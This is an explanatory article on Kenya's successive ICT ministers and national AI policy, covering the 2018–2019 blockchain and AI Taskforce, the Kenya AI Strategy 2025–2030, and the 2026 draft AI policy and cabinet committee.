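# Kenya's ICT ministers and the Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030

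## Who has led Kenya's ICT ministry, and what did each do about AI?

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) leads the national government's work on artificial intelligence. It commissioned a study of AI and blockchain in 2018, launched the Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 (the Strategy) on 27 March 2025, and opened a draft AI policy to public comment in July 2026. Four ministers have led the ICT ministry in that time. Joe Mucheru served under President Uhuru Kenyatta. Eliud Owalo, Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u and William Kabogo followed under President William Ruto, who took office in September 2022.

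Kenyan ministers are called Cabinet Secretaries and may not sit in parliament. The president nominates a candidate, and the National Assembly's Committee on Appointments questions the nominee and reports to the full Assembly, which then votes. The committee works under Article 152(2) of the constitution and the Public Appointments (Parliamentary Approval) Act, which it cited when it backed two other nominees in April 2025 (The Star, 2025).

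| Cabinet Secretary | Nominated | Approved | Left office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Mucheru | November 2015 | December 2015 | October 2022 |
| Eliud Owalo | September 2022 | October 2022 | July 2024 |
| Margaret Ndung'u | July 2024 | August 2024 | December 2024 |
| William Kabogo | December 2024 | January 2025 | in office on 28 July 2026 |

Below the minister, a Principal Secretary runs each state department and answers for its budget. John Tanui, who earlier headed the state's technology city at Konza, has been Principal Secretary for ICT since late 2022. He has served under three ministers, Owalo, Ndung'u and Kabogo, and stayed through the drafting and launch of the Strategy, which gave Kenya's AI policy much of its continuity. He still held the post in June 2026, when he met the new Principal Secretary for Basic Education to discuss digital learning (Kibugi, 2026, *PS Tanui, Ololtuaa discuss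 digital learning in schools*).

### Joe Mucheru and the Taskforce, 2018–2019

Mucheru came to government from Google, where he had helped build the company's African business from its Nairobi office, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. His main act on AI was to add it to the remit of a taskforce announced by President Kenyatta. At a symposium at Strathmore University in Nairobi, Kenyatta said the ministry would set up a taskforce on blockchain and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices that exchange data over a network), according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce*. He did not mention AI, but Mucheru included it when he named the team barely 24 hours later, according to CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*.

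Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* lists Gazette Notice 2095 under the date 28 February 2018, and the official Kenya Gazette published it on 9 March. The notice gave the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce (the Taskforce) a remit that also included 5G wireless and the Internet of Things, according to the text quoted by Baraka FM (2018). A distributed ledger, of which blockchain is the best-known kind, is a database that many parties share and no single party can change alone.

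Mucheru wanted a fifteen-year roadmap. According to a news story reposted on the Abacus forum, the Taskforce had three months to recommend what the government could do in the first five years, with further milestones in 2027 and 2032. Baraka FM, however, reported that the notice required only a progress report at three months. The work also had to support Kenyatta's "Big Four" programme of housing, health care, manufacturing and food security.

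Mucheru chose Bitange Ndemo to chair the Taskforce. Ndemo had been the ministry's Permanent Secretary, a post now called Principal Secretary, and was by then a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Nairobi. Internet Society's *Bitange Ndemo* also lists him as an adviser or board member at several organisations, including Safaricom, Kenya's leading telecoms company and the operator of the mobile money service M-Pesa. Safaricom's director of corporate affairs, Stephen Chege, also sat on the Taskforce, as did an IBM researcher, a university dean and the head of a mobile finance company. These people knew the technology well, and some of them worked for companies with a stake in what the state would buy or regulate.

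The Taskforce had eleven publicly named members at its launch and fourteen when its work ended. At the launch, Kenyans.co.ke's *Bitange Ndemo Selected to Lead Blockchain Taskforce* named Ndemo and ten others. The "10-member" figure in the Abacus repost probably leaves out Ndemo, the chairman. When the work ended, the ministry's own writer, Korir (2019), named Ndemo and thirteen others, adding Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi. It is unclear whether the Gazette notice already included these three.

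One member, the university dean John Walubengo, explained in the newspaper Nation why anyone would study the two technologies together. In *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, he argued that an AI system's decisions are only as good as its data, so a country would want to keep its critical datasets on a blockchain. This would solve only part of the problem, because a blockchain makes records hard to tamper with but doesn't stop someone from entering false ones.

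#### Seventeen months instead of three

The Taskforce heard outside experts and companies at the ministry's offices in April 2018. By July it was proposing a digital currency and a register of digital assets, and expected to give Mucheru its final report at the end of that month, according to TechMoran's *Kenya’s Blockchain Taskforce recommending the creation of a local cryptocurrency* (2018). In November a member, Michael Onyango, told a university audience that a 192-page report was ready, according to Kondo's *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (2018). He said the Taskforce had received about 150 presentations, met about 90 people, and asked for an appointment with the minister to hand over the report.

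Another eight months later, on 1 April 2019, the consultant Ali Hussein asked Ndemo by name why the report was still not out. His message, *Blockchain Taskforce Report* (Hussein, 2019), went to the mailing list of the Kenya ICT Action Network, a forum for people who follow technology policy. The delay was evidently not limited to AI, since another member replied with a list of six documents on which the network was awaiting action, including a draft ICT policy from 2016 and the data protection bill.

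Ndemo handed the report to Mucheru on 25 July 2019, almost seventeen months after the Taskforce began. The published version, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, had 123 pages, according to Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya’s Blockchain adoption*. That is 69 fewer than Onyango had described. Citizen TV's *Cryptocurrency plan will radically transform Kenya’s monetary system* called it a revised report, so the Taskforce probably cut the text after Onyango described it. Neither the ministry nor the Taskforce publicly explained what was removed.

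#### What the Taskforce recommended

The first of the Taskforce's twelve recommendations addressed corruption. It reasoned that officials cannot secretly alter a record on a blockchain, so auditors and police can follow a transaction from end to end. Land was the standard example. Ndemo said a blockchain land registry would help citizens prove what they own and borrow against it (ITWeb Africa, *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption*, 2019). The Taskforce asked the government to computerise all land records and amend two land acts before introducing electronic titles.

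The Taskforce proposed that the electoral commission tally votes on a blockchain, starting with elections for county assembly members and moving up to the presidential election once people trusted the system. It cited Sierra Leone's 2018 presidential election as a precedent, but that country's electoral commission denied having used blockchain. A Swiss company had recorded some of the results as an observer.

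The Taskforce's boldest proposals concerned money. It wanted the Central Bank of Kenya to create a digital currency that would be legal tender, and to see trials of initial coin offerings, in which an issuer raises funds by selling new digital tokens to the public. It suggested that Kenya could borrow less abroad by issuing "an infrastructure coin or one that deals with the problem of unemployment". *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (Ogundeji, 2019) quoted the passage at length. The passage does not specify what buyers would get. The coin would be domestic debt if the state had to repay them. Otherwise, citizens would bear the risk of the project.

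Ndemo had mixed the two ideas a year earlier, when he spoke of introducing the digital currency itself through a coin offering. Citizen TV's report on the proposal also noted that Kenyan investors had lost millions of shillings at the start of 2019 to a pyramid scheme presented as a Bitcoin investment.

AI had a smaller part in all this. The cryptocurrency news site BitcoinKE summarised the twelve recommendations in a line each, and not one of its lines names AI as the tool. That reflects the site's interests to a degree, since fuller accounts do contain some uses:

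- banks and the Central Bank would use AI along with blockchain to spot signs of fraud;
- food safety officials would use it to trace unsafe products;
- farmers would get training through it;
- pupils would get personalised virtual lessons, an idea Ndemo raised at the handover.

Several of these applications are sensible, but the Taskforce gave much less space to how the state should govern AI. South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* reports that it called for regulation that would protect citizens and leave companies room to innovate, and for public investment in infrastructure and skills. As a first step, the Taskforce proposed a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before general rules exist. It also wanted a "brain trust" to manage new technologies across government. Press accounts of the report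 mention no AI law and no dedicated regulator.

Peter Dole, whose company ran a land registry on a blockchain, told Ogundeji that the plans were too centralised, and asked for disclosure of interests in whatever the Taskforce recommended. Dole had a commercial interest of his own, but his request was fair because the Taskforce's members included Safaricom and IBM staff.

#### What came of it

Mucheru accepted the report warmly and said the government would fully support the recommendations. He added that Kenyans would give their views before the document went to parliament. He was a little more careful when he told the technology site Techweez (2019), "We will definitely examine and support them." He called the Taskforce's proposal to make the governor of the Central Bank the world's first "digital currency" governor "bold and interesting", according to CGTN Africa's *Task force report recommends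 use of cryptocurrency in Kenya*.

The governor, Patrick Njoroge, had no such wish, and had said a week before the handover that Kenya was "miles away" from accepting cryptocurrency as legal tender. His opposition was the main obstacle to the financial proposals, because they depended on the Central Bank and the ICT minister had no authority over it. The bank published a discussion paper on a digital currency in 2022, but concluded the following year that one was not a compelling priority in the short to medium term.

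The other proposals fared unevenly.

- **Coin offerings.** Kenya never issued an infrastructure coin. It did eventually pass a law on digital assets, but by another route. In a notice on its *Draft National Policy on Virtual Assets and Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2025), Kenya's National Treasury credited the draft to a multi-agency task force of its own. Ruto signed the resulting Virtual Asset Service Providers Act on 15 October 2025, according to PwC Kenya's *Legal Bulletin* (2026). The Act provides for the supervision of companies that deal in such assets, which is closer to the regulators' caution of 2019 than to Ndemo's hopes.
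- **Sandboxes.** Kenya has them, though the Taskforce can claim little credit for the first. The Capital Markets Authority had opened one earlier in 2019 and kept crypto-assets out of it. The catalogue entry for OECD's *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya* appears beside a second sandbox, at the Communications Authority, without a date for it.
- **AI regulation and skills.** Mucheru left office in October 2022 without a national AI strategy or an AI law. Both subjects came back in the Strategy, almost six years after the handover.

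The Taskforce's main effect was probably to put AI on the ministry's agenda when few African governments had it on theirs. Its plan of action mostly failed. The plan tied AI to blockchain, whose most ambitious uses the Central Bank opposed, and it came too late in Kenyatta's second term for Mucheru to do much with it.

### Eliud Owalo, 2022–2024

Ruto named Owalo to the ministry in September 2022, in his first cabinet. Owalo was a management consultant who had worked for the opposition leader Raila Odinga before joining Ruto's campaign. His programme centred on fibre-optic cable, public Wi-Fi hotspots and moving government services online. AI needs networks and digital records, but these projects were not AI policy, and Kenya still had no AI strategy, law or regulator when he left.

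Owalo lost the post in July 2024, when Ruto dismissed almost the entire cabinet after weeks of youth-led protests against a tax bill. He then reappointed several of the dismissed ministers, a step the High Court upheld in a split decision two years later, according to Capital FM's *High Court Upholds Ruto’s Reappointment of Fired Cabinet Secretaries In Split Ruling* (2026). Ruto gave Owalo a post in the president's office instead of returning him to the cabinet, and the ICT ministry went to a newcomer.

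### Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, 2024

Ndung'u was the specialist among Ruto's three ICT ministers and the only one who had worked on national technology policy before taking office. She holds a doctorate in information systems from the University of Nairobi and had more than 28 years' experience in the field, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Ms. Margaret Nyambura Ndung’u*. She had also helped write and carry out the Kenya National Digital Masterplan, the government's ten-year plan for digital infrastructure, services and skills.

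Kenya's Parliament listed her among the nominees for the new cabinet. The vetting committee approved her and 18 others and rejected only the nominee for the gender ministry, according to NTV Kenya's *Vetting team approves 19 CS nominees, rejects Stella Lang’at*. She took office in August 2024.

She held the post for little more than four months. In December 2024 Ruto reshuffled the cabinet, gave her ministry to Kabogo and nominated her as high commissioner to Ghana. He did not publicly assess her work. Her term fell midway through the drafting of the Strategy, and she left before the ministry launched it. It would be unfair to judge her on results, and it is hard to say how much of the final text is hers.

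### William Kabogo, since 2025

Kabogo's appointment put a politician back in charge of the ministry. He had been a member of parliament for Juja and then governor of Kiambu, a populous county on the edge of Nairobi. At his vetting he relied on his record as governor, telling the committee that he had moved all of Kiambu's revenue collection to a digital system and that his familiarity with the digital world "gives me a head start", as The Star (2025) reported. That experience is relevant to moving public services online, but less so to questions about data, computing power or the regulation of AI models.

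The committee considered Kabogo together with the nominees for agriculture and trade. It looked at their academic credentials, training and experience, and received 16 memoranda from the public (Kisia, 2025). The Assembly approved all three by acclamation on 16 January 2025 (Kisia, 2025). Kabogo launched the Strategy ten weeks later. Given that timing, he inherited most of the text from his predecessors and from Tanui's department, and his own record on AI is mainly what the ministry has done with the Strategy since.

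The clearest public statement of his views came in July 2026, when the ministry asked for comments on its draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. He said that every technological revolution offers a choice between adopting an innovation and shaping its future, and that he wanted Kenya to shape it. He promised that public comments would influence how Kenya "governs AI, fosters innovation, protects fundamental rights" and develops talent. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) published the appeal on 28 July, one week before the ministry's 4 August deadline for written comments.

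Kabogo spoke in favour of both innovation and rights, but did not say which should take priority when they conflict or name any use of AI that he would restrict. He said he wants the policy to make Kenya "Africa's leading digital economy". Like Mucheru, he presented new technology mainly as a way for Kenya to get ahead, but he has made AI the focus and left blockchain aside.

His other concerns as minister include cybercrime, online gender-based violence and the misuse of personal data, which Kihaki covers in *Govt steps up safety against cybersecurity and data privacy*. The article, which names him as minister, is undated but was online by 7 October 2026. Whether he still held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

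## What does the Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030 say, and how was it made?

*Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* by Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (2025), which Kabogo launched, has 88 numbered pages. The first three chapters fill 48 pages and describe AI, Kenya's position in it and how the drafters worked. Chapter 5 contains the commitments, mostly in tables of projects and indicators. The Strategy is a government plan without the force of law, so it creates no duties for companies that build or sell AI.

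### Drafting, April 2024 to March 2025

Work on the strategy began while Owalo was minister. About 70 people from industry, universities, government and civil society met in Nairobi on 8 April 2024 to start the project, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that promotes the use of data in development, ran the project for the ministry. Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi was the lead consultant. Owili and Aoko's *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan* says the strategy took more than two years to develop. That figure may include the time since the 2022 Digital Masterplan, which called for an AI strategy, because the drafting project took just under a year.

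The European Union and Germany's development ministry financed the Strategy through GIZ, the German government's development agency. In the acknowledgments, Tanui also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support. GIZ also had four of the working group's 24 members, while the ICT ministry had three, Safaricom two and Microsoft one. The ministry controlled the steering committee, with seven of its eight seats, and takes sole responsibility for the text. The Strategy, which was itself foreign-funded, lists reliance on foreign funding as a weakness of Kenyan AI.

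The drafters began by reviewing other countries' strategies and holding three large workshops, where participants discussed the vision and elected the working group. The group met four times in person and twice online. Meanwhile, the team interviewed officials and development agencies, held focus groups with companies, academics and civil society, organised town halls at innovation hubs in the counties, and ran an online survey. They used all this to compile a list of strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, from which they derived the projects. Two validation workshops followed, the first for public bodies and the second for people working in AI, and participants "were largely in agreement" with the result.

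The range of methods was respectable, but they mostly reached people already interested in technology. The survey's answers came from only 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mainly from academia, civil society and business, and the Strategy doesn't give the number of respondents. The drafters also ranked eight groups by their interest in the Strategy and their influence over it. They put citizens among the "customers", whom the ministry should involve "periodically", and foreign development agencies among the investors, who "must be involved". They rated regulators, including the Central Bank, as influential but not very interested, and thought keeping them informed was enough. That looks risky, given that the Central Bank had opposed the Taskforce's financial plans.

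The wider public had less than a week to comment on the draft, which was about 70 pages long. The ministry opened the consultation on Tuesday 14 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications, and Technology opened consultation*, and closed it on Sunday 19 January. In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025), the ministry cited the constitution's requirement of public participation and asked people to use a template with the exact wording of each provision, a proposed amendment and a reason. The final Strategy's account of how it was made ends with the validation workshops and omits this consultation, so it is hard to tell whether any comment changed the text.

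#### Whose Strategy is it?

Kabogo signed the foreword, but most of the work was done before he took office. The draft, the ministry's *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (2025), appeared two days before the National Assembly approved him and already describes both validation workshops. The acknowledgments in the final version thank "our Cabinet Secretary" for "her support". Ndung'u was the only woman among the ICT ministers of the period, so the passage probably refers to her and was never updated.

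The other dates fit. Companies were giving their views by 16 August 2024, the month Ndung'u took office, at a meeting held by the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA). The pronoun doesn't prove the timing, because the January draft has no acknowledgments and the passage may have been added later. But the project seems to have started under Owalo, taken most of its shape under Ndung'u and been finished under Kabogo.

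The ministry revised the text between January and March. The final introduction warns of automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, none of which the draft's introduction mentions. The ministry also added a commitment to data sovereignty (national control over data about Kenyans) and cybersecurity to the executive summary. The editing was hurried in places, and one table still contains an instruction to expand the definition of skills to cover people outside technology.

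### Kenya's starting point

The drafters relied on two outside assessments of how ready Kenya is for AI. The first used UNESCO's method for reviewing a country's laws, society, education, economy and technology. It found that Kenya had a legal base in the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers automated decisions, but no rules specific to AI. It also found that women and minorities were underrepresented in the field, universities offered too few AI courses, and employers wanted far more people with AI skills than they could find. In early 2024, about 22.7 million Kenyans, or 40.8% of the population, used the internet. Access to 5G was 0.6%.

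The second assessment was the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. The Strategy's figures from it need care. The final text ranks Kenya's infrastructure 101st in the world with a score of 40.19%, but also gives 40.19% as the score for government readiness. The same row as the infrastructure score lists a combined score of 51.58% for Kenya's data and infrastructure.

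The error probably began in the January draft, where the ministry presented 101st and 40.19% as Kenya's overall rank and score but placed them in a row about infrastructure. An editor apparently mistook the row's label for the name of the measure. The draft also gives 40.19% for government readiness, which may be a second copying error, since two different measures would rarely match to two decimal places. The figures are most plausibly Kenya's overall rank and score, and are not safe to quote for infrastructure or government readiness.

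Kenya also scored 44.44% for data availability and 48.8% for innovation capacity, against 32.93% for sub-Saharan Africa. These scores fit what the drafters heard in interviews, where people praised Kenya's start-ups and geothermal power but complained of paper records, scarce finance and the dominance of large foreign companies. They also said that many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as labelling data.

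### The vision and the seven themes

The strategy's vision is for Kenya to be "a regional leader in AI R&D, innovation and commercialization" that brings inclusive development. International Science Council (2026) also describes regional leadership as the primary aim. The executive summary goes further and speaks of making Kenya a global leader in developing AI models, but the rest of the text gives little reason to expect this. The strategy says that the leading countries are pulling away and that Kenya lacks computing power, advanced specialists and research money.

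Eight principles are meant to guide the work:

- inclusivity and non-discrimination;
- participation and co-creation;
- transparency and accountability;
- ethical and responsible AI;
- cultural preservation;
- environmental sustainability;
- economic benefit and self-sufficiency;
- a "local first" approach, which favours Kenyan talent and products.

The Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030 aims to make the country a net exporter of AI technology, and it proposes changing procurement rules so that government buys local AI products first. But it also relies on foreign companies for data centres and on foreign specialists to fill skills gaps. It doesn't explain what should happen when a foreign product is cheaper or better.

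Chapter 5 sorts the projects into three pillars and four enablers. The table gives an example project from each, with the indicator for that project's objective.

| Theme | Flagship project | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar: infrastructure | Three AI-capable data centres within five years | Number of local data centres that meet the chosen standard |
| Pillar: data | Local "data labs" with cleaned datasets for researchers and developers | Number of labs; share of datasets usable for training |
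| Pillar: research and innovation | A toolkit with cloud credits and public data for 500 start-ups | Number of new hires in AI development and deployment |
| Enabler: talent | An AI curriculum for schools | Number of schools that teach foundational AI and data skills |
| Enabler: governance | A national AI risk and safety institute | Number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted |
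| Enabler: investment | Training for at least 1,000 potential investors | Private money in government-led AI projects, in US dollars |
| Enabler: ethics and inclusion | Mandatory ethical impact assessments for AI in the public sector | Fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI |

The planned data centres are an example of how the scheme works at each level. The goal is to modernise Kenya's digital infrastructure for AI. One objective under that goal is to improve high-performance computing, meaning clusters of machines powerful enough to train AI models. The project for that objective is to build three data centres to TIA-942, an American standard that covers areas such as power, cooling and cabling. The expected outcomes are more computing power in Kenya and more capacity to train models there. Officials would then count the centres that meet the standard and measure how much of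 the public sector's computing capacity is connected to the AI cluster.

This is one of the better targets because anyone can check in 2030 whether the three centres exist. It is still a weak test of computing power, because a centre can meet the standard with few AI chips. The indicator mentions graphics processors, the chips used to train most large models, but sets no number. The table also gives no cost, starting figure or yearly milestones, and names no agency that has to build the centres.

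Many of the other indicators have no target. Officials are meant to count start-ups, patents, datasets or women working in AI, with no set number that would amount to success. A few indicators have firm targets, such as two public-private infrastructure projects in five years and a 100% pass rate in cybersecurity audits. The OECD accurately describes the tables as a structured framework with measurable indicators for every theme, but the results can be hard to interpret. A fall in reported incidents, for instance, could mean safer AI or fewer people reporting.

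Some of the strategy's projects look unrealistic. The most ambitious is to build a national AI chip factory within five years and export chips to the rest of Africa. Chip factories need steady electricity, large amounts of clean water and highly trained engineers, but the strategy lists inconsistent power and water and a "huge shortage" of advanced AI experts among its own limitations. It also proposes assembling devices locally, which is a much more realistic place to start.

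The plans for using AI are more modest and more convincing. The Strategy prioritises eight areas: health, education, agriculture, public services, security, small businesses, the creative sector and sustainability. Examples include a chatbot on pregnancy and childbirth in local languages, tutoring software, fertiliser recommendations, and audio versions of farming advice. These fit the emphasis elsewhere in chapter 5 on small models that can run on cheap devices, and none of them depends on a Kenyan chip industry.

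### Policy first, law later

The ministry intends to regulate AI in stages. It would start with a national policy on AI and emerging technologies, followed by a "soft regulatory framework". The strategy does not define this term, but it usually means guidelines and voluntary standards. Regulatory sandboxes, which the Taskforce had also proposed, would then provide evidence for firmer rules. An AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act would come only "as AI matures in Kenya". Meanwhile, the ministry would review existing laws on employment, intellectual property and computer crime.

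The Strategy sets no date for any of the stages and doesn't define maturity, so a minister could claim to be following the plan whether they introduced a bill next month or waited until 2030.

This order is a compromise between opposing views. Some survey respondents wanted AI to develop its potential before the state imposed rules, with public participation shaping the policy, while others wanted clear policies and laws from the outset. The Strategy gives no percentages, so it is unclear which group was larger. Focus groups warned that too much regulation would especially hurt small companies. Town hall participants wanted a legal framework that was unified but flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

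The case for waiting is that Kenya would learn from the sandboxes before it fixed rules in law, and would spare small companies the cost of complying with rules that soon go out of date. The best case against waiting comes from the Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030 itself, which says that the lack of AI-specific rules creates uncertainty, deterring investment and keeping some industries and public bodies from adopting AI. It also says the existing laws on data protection and cybercrime are insufficient. If both claims are right, a long wait would leave citizens poorly protected without doing much for business.

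Kabogo set a faster timetable than the one in the strategy. Kimani (2025) reported in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* that he promised at the launch to send an AI bill to parliament within four months, or by late July 2025. A policy was supposed to come before the bill, but the ministry's draft of it did not reach public comment until a year after that deadline.

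### What it covers on safety

Safety in the Strategy mostly means protection against misuse, unfair treatment and loss of control over data. The Strategy proposes countering cyberattacks with a task force on AI threats, within a planned national cybersecurity centre, and with systems to detect such threats in critical sectors. It proposes countering disinformation through partnerships with global technology companies and a public awareness campaign. Citizens would also get a way to complain about AI and seek redress, possibly through the ombudsman.

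The proposed risk and safety institute could become the most important of these measures, but the Strategy mentions it in a single line and specifies no staff, powers or budget. The ministry would also write local safety standards and audit products against them, though it is unclear whether the institute or some other body would do the audits.

Several interviewees asked the government to define AI safety for the Global South, the poorer countries that mostly use AI systems built elsewhere. The request is sensible because a chatbot that performs well in English may give dangerous medical advice in a Kenyan language, and a test designed in California might not reveal the problem. The drafters recorded the request but did not define AI safety, although their list of key terms defines AI governance and edge computing.

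The Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030 treats job losses similarly. People at the town halls asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers displaced by automation. The strategy promises to address displacement "proactively", and chapter 5 offers training and a review of labour law, but no income support.

The Strategy doesn't address risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. It cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments took up the risks of such models, but only in its survey of what other countries are doing. These risks are relevant to Kenya because Kenyans use the models, and the Strategy itself lists dependence on foreign AI among the dangers to national security, though Kenya doesn't build such models and arguably has more pressing problems. If the ministry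 sets up the institute, it would be the natural place for this work.

### The Sh152 billion and the reviews

Kabogo launched the Strategy on 27 March 2025 at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi. The European Union's ambassador and Germany's deputy ambassador, Alexander Fierley, attended. Fierley praised the government for consulting widely so that "no voice was left out", although the consultation lasted only five days.

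The news coverage centred on a cost of 152 billion Kenyan shillings (about $1.2 billion), but the Strategy contains no total cost. Kimani attributed the figure to "the report" and added that half would go to infrastructure, whereas Owili and Aoko attributed it to Kabogo's speech. The ministry's account of the launch, *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, mentions no cost. Most likely, officials announced an estimate at the launch and did not publish the calculation with the plan.

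Some later accounts treated the estimate as a budget. *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, from CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University, states that the government had allocated the full sum, but its source is a press report. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* more accurately calls the cost a financing challenge that the government has yet to resolve.

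The Strategy lists possible funding sources, including public-private partnerships, pension funds, special economic zones, and an innovation fund that would draw on the state's money for research. It gives no amounts for these sources and no order of priority, so the ministry has no stated basis for choosing what to drop if only part of the money arrives.

Several published reviews come from people who helped write the Strategy. Florence Ogonjo, whose review for CIPIT, *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, praises the choice of priority uses as practical, sat on the working group, and a colleague at the centre was the project's legal expert. Richard Odongo of the law firm Bowmans, whom Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development* quotes on the Strategy's scope, was also in the working group. They know the document well, but their approval is weak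 evidence of its quality.

The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists the vision, the eight principles and the priority uses among the strategy's "hits". It also argues that a lack of responsive regulation is holding back AI adoption in Kenya. The strategy's drafters agree, and propose to address this with the staged approach, in which the law comes last.

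The Standard also raises the shortage of skilled professionals, which the Strategy addresses more fully than funding. It proposes AI lessons in schools, common courses in higher education, training for teachers, apprenticeships, and easier work visas for foreign specialists. School lessons will take years to produce an engineer, so until 2030 Kenya would have to rely mainly on the visas and on retraining people who already work in technology. The Strategy also raises the concern that the best of those people will leave for better pay abroad. It proposes mentoring and job placement but no specific measure on pay.

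## How much of the strategy has been carried out?

By December 2026, twenty months into a plan that runs to 2030, Kenya had carried out little of the Strategy. The ministry had drafted the national AI policy that was supposed to come first, and the Cabinet had created a committee to oversee the work. Parliament was considering an AI bill introduced by a senator, not the ministry. There is little public evidence of the promised data centres, data labs or safety institute.

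### The draft AI Policy

*Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026) reports that the ministry began work on the Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy (the draft AI Policy) in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026. A technical committee of academics, officials, civil society groups and start-ups drafted it. iAfrica reported that the Kenya ICT Action Network, the technology policy forum, was the lead implementing partner and that the British High Commission in Nairobi supported the process. Kenya had also relied on a foreign government's help to write the Strategy.

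The ministry launched a "National Dialogue" on 9 March 2026 to gather views, according to Digital Policy Alert, and opened the finished draft to comment on 21 July, three weeks after its own deadline for the final policy. People had two weeks, until 4 August, to respond, which is better than the five days they had for the Strategy but still short for a text that covers the whole economy. In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026), the ministry again asked for the exact wording of each provision and each proposed amendment, a format that suits lawyers better than ordinary citizens.

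The draft policy changes no rules yet, although Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*, presented it as a set of new safeguards. Issaias and Khaoma (2026), two lawyers at Bowmans, point out in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the policy would create no binding obligations by itself. Most of its protections depend on a later law.

#### What it would do

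According to Khusoko (2026), a business news site, the draft covers AI and any other technology that meets at least two of four tests: it evolves rapidly, it can combine with other technologies, it exposes gaps in existing law, and it carries unresolved risks to ethics, safety or rights. Blockchain is among the examples, so the draft partly keeps the Taskforce's pairing of blockchain with AI.

Several proposals go further than the Strategy. The Strategy mentions a risk and safety institute in one line, which the draft expands into a Kenya AI Safety Institute that would test models, "red-team" them (deliberately try to make them misbehave), compare their performance and track incidents. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* also describes a programme to give researchers, public bodies and start-ups affordable computing power. Kenya would ask its East African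 Community partners to tax AI chips as educational equipment so that the hardware costs less.

Under the draft, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies would get published pay benchmarks, mental health support and protection from harmful material. Citizens would have the right to know when they are dealing with an automated system, and this disclosure would not substitute for an explanation, a human review or redress. These commitments are more concrete than the Strategy's promise to handle job losses "proactively".

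The draft would also apply to foreign companies whose systems people use in Kenya, or whose outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. Issaias and Khaoma note that it does not clearly limit this to companies that meant to serve the Kenyan market. A small developer overseas could fall under Kenyan rules without knowing that anyone in Kenya used its product. The Cabinet Secretary could accept compliance with a similar foreign law instead, but the criteria would have to be set later. Critical systems would have to run on computers in Kenya, while less sensitive work could stay on commercial clouds.

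Under the policy, organisations would get two years to assess the risks of AI systems they already run, but three years if those systems are high-risk. The longer deadline looks odd, even though complex systems take longer to assess. If the policy took effect at the start of 2027, high-risk systems could go unassessed until 2030, the Strategy's final year.

#### Who would be in charge?

The proposed structure has three central bodies: a national steering committee, a council created by law, and a secretariat inside the ICT ministry. Regulators, county governments and technical working groups would do much of the work within their own fields. The secretariat, which would coordinate daily work and track results, has the clearest role. The committee and the council are harder to tell apart. Khusoko says the council sets strategic direction, whereas Kambua (2026), in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align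 and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, calls the steering committee the top decision-making level.

Kambua was summarising the comments of CIPESA, a group that works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa. CIPESA doubts that the council would be independent, and wants it to report directly to parliament and have explicit powers to audit AI systems, demand information and enforce the rules. It also wants civil society on the steering committee and mandatory human rights assessments for high-risk systems. Its most practical warning is that many Kenyan institutions are already short of staff and money, so the government should propose only the oversight it can run. The ministry has struggled to fund its existing projects, and three new bodies and a safety institute would be a lot for it to take on.

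In September 2026, Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the country as moving towards a policy. It is unconfirmed whether the government adopted a final version by December.

### The Standing Cabinet Committee

On 30 June 2026, at a meeting chaired by President Ruto, the Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to steer the Strategy, coordinate AI policy across government and oversee the writing of rules (Etyang, 2026, *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*). The Cabinet also expects the committee to promote innovation, better public services and jobs.

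The committee could fix the uncoordinated priorities that the Strategy lists among Kenya's weaknesses. The ICT minister can't order the health or agriculture ministry to build anything, but a group of ministers can settle disputes over who does what and who pays. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* welcomes the committee for this reason, but adds that its value will depend on whether it connects cabinet decisions with the people who carry them out.

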